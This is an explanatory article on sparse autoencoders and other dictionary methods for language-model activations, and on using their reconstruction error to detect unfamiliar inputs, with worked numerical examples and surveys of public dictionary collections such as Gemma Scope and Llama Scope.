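# Sparse dictionaries of transformer activations and reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

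## Background: activations, dictionaries and unfamiliar inputs

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to break down the internal state of a language model. For each word or word-piece of the input, that state is a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which the dictionary approximates as a sum of a few of its directions. The sum is seldom exact, and the difference between it and the original vector is the reconstruction error. Some researchers propose treating a large error as a warning that the input is unlike the model's training data. The dictionaries come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. The idea of using the error as a warning comes from anomaly detection, an older field concerned with detecting machine failures, fraud and intruders.

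### One token through one block

Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. An activation is the vector for one token at one point in this process. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

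Take the token "bank" in "the river burst its bank". Inside a block, the attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, here perhaps from "river", and adds the result to the vector for "bank". The feed-forward layer (papers write MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then works on that one vector alone and adds its own output. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, a study of how fine-tuning disturbs a model's stored facts, put the two steps in two equations. With $x_{\ell-1}$ for the vector that enters block $\ell$, they amount to

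$$b = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(x_{\ell-1})), \qquad x_\ell = b + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b)).$$

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. The notation omits the earlier tokens' vectors, which attention also takes as input. The block outputs $x_\ell$, the vector that most of the dictionaries discussed below are trained to reconstruct.

The attention and feed-forward layers each add to the vector rather than replacing it, so the output of any block is the embedding plus everything these layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier ones added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that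 cancels it.

### Many properties, few dimensions

Most of the 4,096 numbers do not have a meaning of their own, such as French text or legal language, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights that connect to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate is therefore special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two properties are stored along two perpendicular directions. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate responds to both properties, although no information has been lost. If this were the only problem, reversing the rotation would separate the properties again.

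A worse problem is that directions can overlap, and no rotation removes the overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Past that number some of them overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up part of its neighbours. There is some reason to expect superposition in the residual stream, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

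The arrangement works because of sparsity, meaning that a given token shows only a few of the properties a text could have. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, each standing for one property. If only the first property is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the original strengths exactly, so two dimensions can represent three properties when only one is present at a time. If all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no rule can distinguish this input from one with none of the properties.

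The assumption behind sparse dictionaries follows from this picture. An activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m,$$

where $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions and, for any one token, nearly all the weights $z_i$ are zero. This remains a hypothesis. In its favour, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many of the directions researchers have found are more specific in meaning than single neurons, and that some of them demonstrably influence what the model does. On the other side, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work in which meaningful properties sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. This matters for everything that follows, because whatever part of an activation is not a sparse sum may end up in the reconstruction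 error, on perfectly ordinary text as well as on strange text.

### The dictionary and what it misses

Nobody knows the true directions in a trained model, so researchers estimate them from a large sample of activations. The estimated set is the dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom (papers also say feature, latent or concept). The list of weights for one activation is its sparse code. The atoms with non-zero weight form the support, and the number of atoms in the support is called L0. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes the code in one step and rebuilds the activation from it. If $x$ is the original activation, $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the atoms and $z$ is the code, the rebuilt activation is $Dz$ (some versions add a constant vector) and the reconstruction error is $x - Dz$. When the error is used as a score, its squared length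 is taken, $\|x - Dz\|^2$.

Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a code may use only one of them. The activation $(3, 4)$ is five times the last atom, so its error is zero. The activation $(4, 3)$ has the same length, but its best one-atom approximation is $(2.88, 3.84)$, which leaves a squared error of 1.96. If the code may use two atoms, that error is also zero. The error therefore depends not only on the activation but also on which atoms the dictionary contains and how many of them the code may use.

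A small error doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. In the example of the three properties that cancel, a dictionary would reconstruct the zero vector perfectly using no atoms, so the code would wrongly indicate that all three properties were absent.

### Flagging what an autoencoder rebuilds badly

Researchers have used reconstruction error to flag abnormal inputs for about thirty years. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995) trained a network to reproduce spectra from a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, its error was larger on measurements from a faulty motor than on healthy ones. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) trained an autoencoder only on positive examples of a concept and treated inputs it reconstructed poorly as novel. Both methods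 are practical when normal data is plentiful but there are few or no examples of the cases to be detected.

*Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*, by Hawkins, He and colleagues, gives the standard reason why reconstruction error should reveal unfamiliar inputs. Training lowers the average error over all the data, and common patterns count heavily toward that average, so the network learns to reproduce them but still reproduces rare ones badly. When Hawkins and colleagues ranked 567,497 records of web connections by reconstruction error, all 2,211 intrusions fell in the top one percent.

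Reconstruction error can reveal abnormal inputs only if the network cannot reconstruct every input well. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that a network free to copy its input would have zero error on both normal and abnormal data. Every method of this kind therefore imposes some restriction, often a bottleneck, which is a middle layer much narrower than the input. Principal component analysis, which the review treats as the default baseline, keeps only the few perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

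Autoencoders can learn to reconstruct anomalies well despite the restrictions placed on them, and *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023) reports that this happens often. *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) reports that detecting anomalies by reconstruction error seems to work when the normal data belong to a single class, but fails in a setting where they come from several classes and the anomalies from one. The second finding is a concern for language models, whose normal data include many kinds of text, such as recipes, case law and source code.

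The sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines this tradition with sparse coding, which rebuilds data from a few elements, or atoms, of a large learned dictionary. Its middle layer may be wider than its input because sparsity serves as the restriction. Interpretability researchers began using SAEs around 2023 to find readable directions inside language models, and for that purpose the error is simply something to minimize. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue in *At the Edge of Understanding* that the error can also be a signal. If the dictionary approximates the model's space of activations well, an unexpected input should produce a large error, an unusually large number of active atoms, or both. Unlike the autoencoder of Petsche and colleagues, which rebuilt measurements of the motor itself, an SAE rebuilds the activations that another network computes from the input.

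### Shift, and how to score a detector

Much of machine learning assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Distribution shift is any departure from that assumption, and an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than some stated set of data. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) ask whether a model's activations can be used to distinguish requests within an assistant's intended scope from requests outside it. They test two regimes, which differ in the size of the shift. In the far-OOD regime, the normal texts are newsgroup posts and the foreign ones come from other collections, including film reviews. In the near-OOD regime, both kinds come from one collection, such as short news items, and differ only in topic or intent. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect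 because they have the same style and format as the normal texts.

A detector assigns each input a score, and the usual summary of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two familiar inputs score 1 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones score 2 and 5. The 5 is higher than both familiar scores, and the 2 is higher than only the 1, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that familiar inputs tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

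AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, and it can raise too many false alarms there even if its AUROC is good. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching 95% of two unfamiliar inputs means catching both, so the threshold can be no higher than 2. The familiar input with score 3 is then also flagged, and FPR95 is 50%.

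Reconstruction error also has a rival that needs no dictionary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the mean of a set of normal activations, in units of that set's spread in each direction:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records the spread. If the normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two, a displacement of 5 counts as half a unit along the first and as five units along the second. An activation can lie far from the mean by this measure and still be an easy sum of two atoms, so the two scores need not agree.

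### Unfamiliar to what?

For the motor, "unfamiliar" had one meaning, because the healthy spectra were both the network's training data and the definition of normal. With a dictionary for a language model, these roles are separate, and "unfamiliar" may be relative to any of three different sets of data.

The model's training data are the text the language model learned from. For large models this is a vast and mostly unpublished mixture, and Suresh and colleagues concede that truly out-of-distribution text is hard to define for such models. The dictionary's training data are the text whose activations were used to fit the dictionary, and this set is often smaller and different in kind. The reference set is the inputs that someone treats as normal when setting the threshold. For Shaheen and Mendelson, it consists of examples within the assistant's remit, so a film review falls outside it even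 though the model has very likely learned from thousands of them.

Studies differ in how far they separate these. For their small-scale experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained both a model and its dictionaries on the same 650 million tokens of simple synthetic stories, so the same text is unfamiliar to both. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used an existing dictionary that its makers had fitted to activations from a collection of chatbot conversations. If the input is a paragraph of tax law, Llama's training data probably included plenty of statutes, but the dictionary's may have included almost none. If the operator runs a cooking assistant, the paragraph is certainly outside the reference set.

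The reconstruction error can depend on both the model's training data and the dictionary's. The reference set only fixes the value above which an error counts as large, unless someone also used it to fit the dictionary. A large error on the tax paragraph might show only that the dictionary lacks atoms for legal language, while the model handles the text without difficulty. An operator could then wrongly conclude that the model could not process the text well.

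## How a dictionary is fitted to block outputs

The makers of a dictionary choose which text to run through the model, which activations to keep and how many atoms each code can use. These choices affect whether the dictionary contains atoms for legal language, for example. They also affect the size of the error on ordinary text, and the error on an unfamiliar input has to be clearly larger than that to stand out. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-documented collection of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models.

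### From text to stored vectors

Fitting a dictionary starts with choosing a layer and a site within it. Lieberum and colleagues fit separate dictionaries to the output of the attention layer, the output of the feed-forward layer, and the block output $x_\ell$, which is the residual stream after the block has added both. Each dictionary is specific to one site in one layer of one model, so a full set for a model with dozens of layers needs dozens of dictionaries per site.

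Next, researchers run a large body of text through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and collect the vector that each token produces at the chosen site. For Gemma 2 9B, the vectors from eight billion tokens at a single site and layer fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole Gemma Scope project saved about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored the vectors so they could try many settings on the same data. They estimate that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again. Smaller projects compute vectors as they need them. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fitted dictionaries to Llama 3.1 8B with at most 2.6 million token positions of Wikipedia text, over a thousand times fewer than the smallest run in Gemma Scope.

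Tokens from the same document tend to produce similar vectors, so a training batch from one document would pull the dictionary toward that document's topic. Shuffling prevents this. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle in buckets of about a million vectors. They suspect a perfect shuffle wouldn't help much more, but did not check.

The first token needs special treatment because in some models its activation is far longer than the others, and the loss squares the error. A vector 100 times longer than usual, with the same relative error, adds 10,000 times as much to the loss, so a handful of them could dominate the fit. For *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen Team (2026) filtered out activations of extreme length, which appeared most often at the first token of a sequence in two of the smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues skipped padding and the special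 tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. When they fitted dictionaries to a chat model, they also skipped the fixed prefix that opens the user's turn, because its tokens have much longer activations too. These dictionaries are not fitted to the skipped positions, so a detector that scores those positions anyway will probably find a huge error on every prompt, familiar or not.

The remaining vectors differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a sparsity penalty that suits one layer would be far too weak or too strong in another. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divide all vectors from a site by one constant, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1. After training, they fold the constant into the dictionary's weights so that users can feed in raw activations.

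Scaling activations by a single constant doesn't change their relative spread across directions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) instead whitens the activations in its experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, applying a linear transformation that gives them equal spread in every direction. Reconstruction error measured on whitened vectors gives heavy weight to small differences along directions that originally had little spread, much as the Mahalanobis distance does, while error measured on the original vectors depends mostly on the directions with large spread.

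### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which computes the code $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and $b$ and $c$ are constant vectors. The matrix $W$ has one row per atom, so the $i$-th entry of $Wx + b$ is a provisional strength for atom $i$, written $a_i$ below. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and its smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 atoms, so $W$ and $D$ each contain nearly 38 million numbers.

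Training starts from random atoms, with $W$ as the transpose of $D$. The optimizer takes a batch of 4,096 vectors, computes the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Four billion tokens allow about a million such steps. For most designs the loss has the form

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S$ is larger for codes that are less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a sparser code.

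### Three ways to keep the code sparse

The original design uses a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalizes the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm):

$$z_i = \max(0, a_i), \qquad S(z) = \sum_i z_i.$$

Researchers want to limit the number of active atoms, but this count stays constant under small changes, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of the strengths does provide one, but it also penalizes strength. Suppose an activation is exactly $t$ times one atom of length 1, and the code gives that atom strength $z$. The loss is then $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = t - \lambda/2$. With $t = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best code is 4.5 and the squared error is 0.25, even though the dictionary contains the right atom. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that the penalty rewards smaller strengths even when the support does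 not change.

This shrinkage makes the error harder to use as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. If an activation combines several perpendicular atoms, each adds 0.25 to the error, so the error grows with the number of properties a token has, even if those properties are all familiar. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing the lengths of the original and rebuilt activations as one check for shrinkage.

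Another problem with the L1 penalty is that it can be lowered without using fewer atoms. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every atom cuts the penalty in half but leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every atom at length 1.

TopK drops the penalty and limits the count directly:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

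The loss is then the squared error alone, so no penalty shrinks the surviving strengths. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. TopK reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 while reconstructing the activations as well or better. Its weakness is that a comma and a loaded legal term each get $k$ atoms, even though inputs may contain different amounts of structure, as Shi and colleagues point out. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total number of active atoms for a whole batch and lets the number vary between tokens.

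JumpReLU gives each atom its own threshold $\theta_i$ and penalizes the count itself:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad S(z) = \|z\|_0.$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is L0. In the one-atom example, keeping the atom at full strength adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $t^2$, so it is best to keep the atom when $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 5 stays 5 and the error is zero. A strength of 0.8 is below the threshold, so the atom is dropped and the error is 0.64. The L1 design would have kept the atom at 0.3.

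The thresholds are hard to learn because, for almost any single token, moving $\theta_i$ slightly changes neither the count nor the error, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoided this problem by using the average over many tokens, which does change smoothly. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly removes atom $i$ from the tokens where its provisional strength was just above the threshold. Each removal lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but usually increases the error. Their method estimates the net effect from tokens that fall within a narrow window around the threshold, then moves the threshold in the direction that reduces the total. A very narrow window contains too few tokens for a steady estimate, and a wide one biases it.

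Rajamanoharan and colleagues fitted dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms to three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. It consistently beat Gated SAEs, an earlier design that also separates choosing which atoms to use from estimating their strengths.

For detection, the more important difference may be whether L0 can vary between inputs. With a ReLU or JumpReLU it can, so a detector can use the number of active atoms as a second score alongside the error. The two scores need to be read together, because extra active atoms may reduce the error. With TopK, the count is $k$ for practically every token, so only the size of the error or the choice of atoms can reveal an unfamiliar input.

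A dictionary trained with TopK can still have a variable L0 when it is used. He et al. trained with TopK and then replaced it with a threshold, set so that $k$ atoms are active on average over the training text. Each atom then switches on or off regardless of how strong the others are, so the number of active atoms in their published dictionaries varies between inputs.

### K-SVD, the older route

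Dictionary learning is much older than its use on language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to work by Olshausen and Field, who modeled natural images as sparse sums, and dates an early application to transformers to 2021. The classical algorithm K-SVD, from 2006, has no encoder. It takes a matrix $Y$ whose columns are activations and looks for a dictionary $D$ and a matrix of codes $Z$ that solve

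$$\min_{D,\,Z} \|Y - DZ\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in each column of } Z,$$

where every atom has length 1. The algorithm alternates between two steps: it finds codes for the current dictionary, then improves the dictionary for the current supports.

Finding the best code with at most $k$ atoms is NP-hard (Mendoza-Smith, 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*), so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. K-SVD therefore commonly uses matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder.

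For the same atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the inner products with the activation $(4, 3)$ are 4, 3 and 4.8. With a limit of two atoms, the pursuit first picks the last atom with strength 4.8, which leaves $(1.12, -0.84)$. It then picks $(1, 0)$ with strength 1.12, which leaves a remainder of $(0, -0.84)$ and a squared error of about 0.71. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the variant that Mendoza-Smith uses, recomputes all the chosen strengths after each pick. This gives strengths of 3.75 and 1.75 for the same two atoms and reduces the error to zero.

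The first two atoms, with strengths 4 and 3, would also have given zero error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes more generally that several sparse codes can represent one activation equally well, even when the dictionary is fixed.

In the second step, K-SVD improves the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes only the samples whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, leaving the part of each sample that this atom should reconstruct. The new atom is the single direction that best fits all these remainders (their first singular vector, which gives the method its name), and the algorithm updates the strengths to match. If two samples leave the remainders $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the new atom is $(1, 0)$, with strength 3 for both, and each sample keeps a squared error of 1. Gradient descent instead moves an atom only slightly toward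 a better fit at each step.

For a long time the cost of K-SVD ruled it out for language models. Earlier implementations handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, scaled it up with three changes:

- They compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms, and between atoms and samples, in advance. Each step of the pursuit then needs only a search, a lookup and a vector addition.
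- They update many atoms in parallel, although the original algorithm goes strictly one by one.
- They use a fresh subset of the samples in each round.

Fitting a dictionary of 4,096 atoms to 2.6 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 20 atoms per code, took about eight minutes. The estimated time for the original algorithm is more than 30 days. With the same dictionary size, going from 40 to 80 atoms per code raised the time for one batch from 11 seconds to 338, but there was no such jump with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms.

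Valentin and colleagues tested their method on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries. At 4,096 atoms, it scored better than the ReLU SAE on nearly every measure except automated interpretability, which is how well a language model can describe what an atom responds to. It was generally competitive with newer SAEs, again except on interpretability. On activations from an image model, it explained slightly more of the variance than an SAE did (0.817 against 0.794), but the SAE did better when a classifier had to recognize image classes from a single atom.

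They suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. That is possible, but both methods also assume that activations are sparse sums. If that assumption is partly wrong, both would fall short in the same way, and we could not detect the error by comparing their scores.

K-SVD also tends to produce atoms that are nearly parallel, especially when codes are very sparse, and near-parallel atoms make codes ambiguous. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. A sufficient condition for a code with $k$ atoms to be unique and recoverable is

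$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least about 0.019, so the theorem can guarantee that a code is unique only if it uses at most 26 atoms. Many published dictionaries use between 50 and 100. At those counts the theorem cannot guarantee uniqueness for any dictionary of this shape, though the codes may still be unique in most cases.

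Once trained, an SAE is faster than a pursuit because its encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per token, but it usually finds a worse code with the same atoms. The optimized pursuit of Valentin and colleagues typically takes less than a millisecond per activation, so time is no longer a strong objection to K-SVD, though they concede that their algorithm is harder to implement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) also used K-SVD to monitor a model that locates runways. They fitted 512 atoms to the model's 384-dimensional activations and used the active atoms to decide when to discard its predictions.

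### Checking the fit

Makers check a dictionary on text that they held out from training, normally from the same source. The basic measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the dictionary with the crudest possible guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always predicting the mean. Many papers instead report the explained variance, usually 1 minus the FVU, but their definitions differ. He and colleagues divide by $\|x\|^2$ without subtracting the mean, which can make the explained variance look much higher. For example, if the mean activation has length 10, the squared distance from the mean averages 4, and the squared error averages 1, then the FVU is 0.25 and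 the dictionary explains 75% of the variance. Dividing by the average of $\|x\|^2$, which is 104, gives 99% for the same dictionary.

The FVU is hard to interpret without the average L0, because a code that uses more atoms can nearly always reconstruct the block output more accurately. Researchers therefore train several dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$ and plot reconstruction accuracy against L0.

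Another way to test whether the lost part matters to the model is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. For a 128K-atom dictionary at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He et al. report a rise of 0.162, which means the geometric average of the correct token's probability falls by about 15%.

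Some papers rescale this into "loss recovered". Mendoza-Smith uses the formula

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. If the three losses are 12.5, 2.7 and 2.5, in the order zero, rebuilt, original, the dictionary recovers 98%. Such percentages flatter a dictionary, because deleting the residual stream wrecks the model and almost anything improves on that.

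The FVU and the rise in prediction loss can disagree, which matters when error is used as a warning. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries made for the base model of Gemma 2 9B to its chat version. Substituting the rebuilt activations raised the prediction loss only slightly more than it did with dictionaries made for the chat model. The transfer looked less successful when measured by the FVU. They tentatively suggest that chat training mostly reweights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, part of the error reflects changes inside the model that barely affect what it writes.

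None of these measures shows whether the atoms mean anything, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 768 atoms for how consistent a pattern each one responded to. The ratings did not differ significantly between TopK and ReLU dictionaries, and in a manual check, about 10% of atoms were uninterpretable.

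A good score also applies only to the kind of text used in the test. Zhang and colleagues report that their dictionaries explain about 93% of the variance for Llama 3.1 8B on further passages from the same Wikipedia collection. This result doesn't show how well the dictionaries would do on source code or chat. Even within one collection, the error depends on a token's position, which an average hides. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero at the first few tokens, then rose quickly and leveled off. A threshold based on long documents may therefore be too lenient for short prompts.

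### Width, sparsity and unused atoms

Lieberum et al. and He et al. both found that adding atoms lowers the error at a given L0, but some error remains. Some new atoms cover topics that the smaller dictionary lacked. In *Llama Scope*, the 128K-atom dictionary for one layer has an atom that responds only to Brexit, while the nearest atom in the 32K version responds to historical movements in general. Others only divide an old atom into more specific cases, which researchers call feature splitting.

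A wide dictionary may also include atoms for frequent combinations of properties. If two properties often occur together, a single atom for the pair means one fewer active atom each time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Lieberum and colleagues consider this plausible and leave open whether it harms later uses of the dictionary. It could help detection, since common combinations would take fewer active atoms to represent than rare ones. But a large error or a high L0 might then mean only that familiar properties occurred in an unusual combination.

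Wider dictionaries need more data, but it is unclear how much more. The smallest dictionary in Gemma Scope was trained on 4 billion tokens and the widest, with about a million atoms, on 16 billion. Valentin, Katz and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms. By that scaling, the widest dictionary, which has 64 times as many atoms as the smallest, would need 4,096 times the samples, but it was trained on only four times as many tokens. This is a reason to distrust the rarest atoms in the wide dictionaries. It doesn't prove that those dictionaries are undertrained, because the bound rests on an idealized statistical model and the small dictionaries may have had far more data than they needed.

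Under TopK, an atom that is never among the $k$ largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and can stay unused for the rest of training. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains such atoms to reconstruct part of what the active ones missed. The Qwen Team gave this loss a weight of 1/32 and reported a negligible number of unused atoms in almost all of their dictionaries. He et al. needed no auxiliary loss. They began training with as many active atoms as the activation has dimensions and lowered the number to $k$ over the first tenth of the steps.

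He and colleagues count an atom as inactive if it never activates in 100,000 tokens, and they consider about 10% inactive atoms acceptable. Their count deliberately includes very rare atoms as well as failures. An unusual input may require one of these rare atoms. For example, an atom for tax law could easily stay inactive through 100,000 tokens of web text and still reconstruct a paragraph of tax law well.

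At the other extreme, a few atoms are active on more than 10% of tokens. In the JumpReLU dictionaries of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, fewer than 80 of about 131,000 atoms (under 0.06%) were this active, and they tended to be harder to interpret than the rest.

### Public dictionaries and the text behind them

Few groups can afford fits on this scale, so most later studies download a published dictionary, and its training text comes with it.

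| Collection | Models | Atoms per dictionary | L0 for one token | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | varies (JumpReLU) | same distribution as Gemma 1's training data |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K | varies (threshold set after TopK training) | SlimPajama |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | fixed at 50 or 100 (TopK) | Qwen's in-house training data |

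Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 dictionaries because its makers released several levels of sparsity for each site. Later studies often load a standard selection labeled "canonical", whose average L0 is close to 100 according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The dictionaries describe Gemma 2, but their training text follows the data mix of Gemma 1, which is mostly English. Lieberum and colleagues measured the rise in prediction loss on different kinds of text. It was smallest on formulaic mathematics exercises and largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect that the Europarl result is due to the shortage of other languages in the training text. A detector built on these dictionaries might therefore flag French parliamentary speeches as unfamiliar even if Gemma 2 handles French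 well.

Llama Scope fits its dictionaries to activations on text from SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, code, books, scientific papers, and questions with answers. It keeps the proportions of the mixture but truncates every document to 1,024 tokens, so the dictionaries are not fitted to activations from later in a long text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used a dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that was fitted to chatbot conversations. Llama Scope covers the same model but was fitted to a much broader mixture of text. A chat message full of slang could therefore have a higher reconstruction error than a paragraph from a statute under one dictionary and a lower error under the other.

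Gemma Scope 2, Google's successor to Gemma Scope, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). It includes both SAEs and transcoders. Transcoders predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so their error does not measure how well a block's output can be rebuilt. Qwen-Scope has an SAE for the residual stream at every layer of its seven models. Six are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is trained to follow instructions. Qwen-Scope keeps TopK at inference, so a detector built on it cannot use the number of active atoms as a score.

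## What reconstruction error can show in theory

The atoms of a language-model dictionary usually span the whole activation space. A code using all of them, with positive or negative strengths, would rebuild any activation exactly, whether or not the input was familiar. Only the limit on the number of atoms makes the error informative, so the meaning of a large error depends on which activations a few atoms can approximate.

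### Many small subspaces instead of one

The weighted sums of two atoms fill a plane, and those of $k$ atoms fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, provided none of the atoms is redundant. Each choice of $k$ atoms gives a different subspace. The activations that a code can rebuild exactly therefore form a union of $k$-dimensional subspaces. If the encoder finds the best code, the squared error is the squared distance to the nearest of them:

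$$E(x) = \min_{|S| \le k}\ \min_{z}\ \|x - D_S z\|^2,$$

where $S$ ranges over the sets of at most $k$ atoms and $D_S$ contains only the atoms in $S$. Most sparse autoencoders also forbid negative strengths. Two atoms then reach only the wedge of their plane that lies between them.

A dictionary with 16,384 atoms, of which 50 may be active at once, has about $10^{146}$ of these subspaces, one for each choice of 50 atoms. Even so, they fill almost none of the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B's activations. The chance that a given 50-dimensional subspace captures a third of the squared length of a vector in a random direction is below $10^{-157}$, so even $10^{146}$ subspaces are unlikely to include one that does. Random noise in place of an activation would almost certainly leave more than two thirds of its squared length as error, which would be easy to detect. But activations from unfamiliar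 text aren't random noise, because the same weights compute them, and they may well fall close to one of the subspaces.

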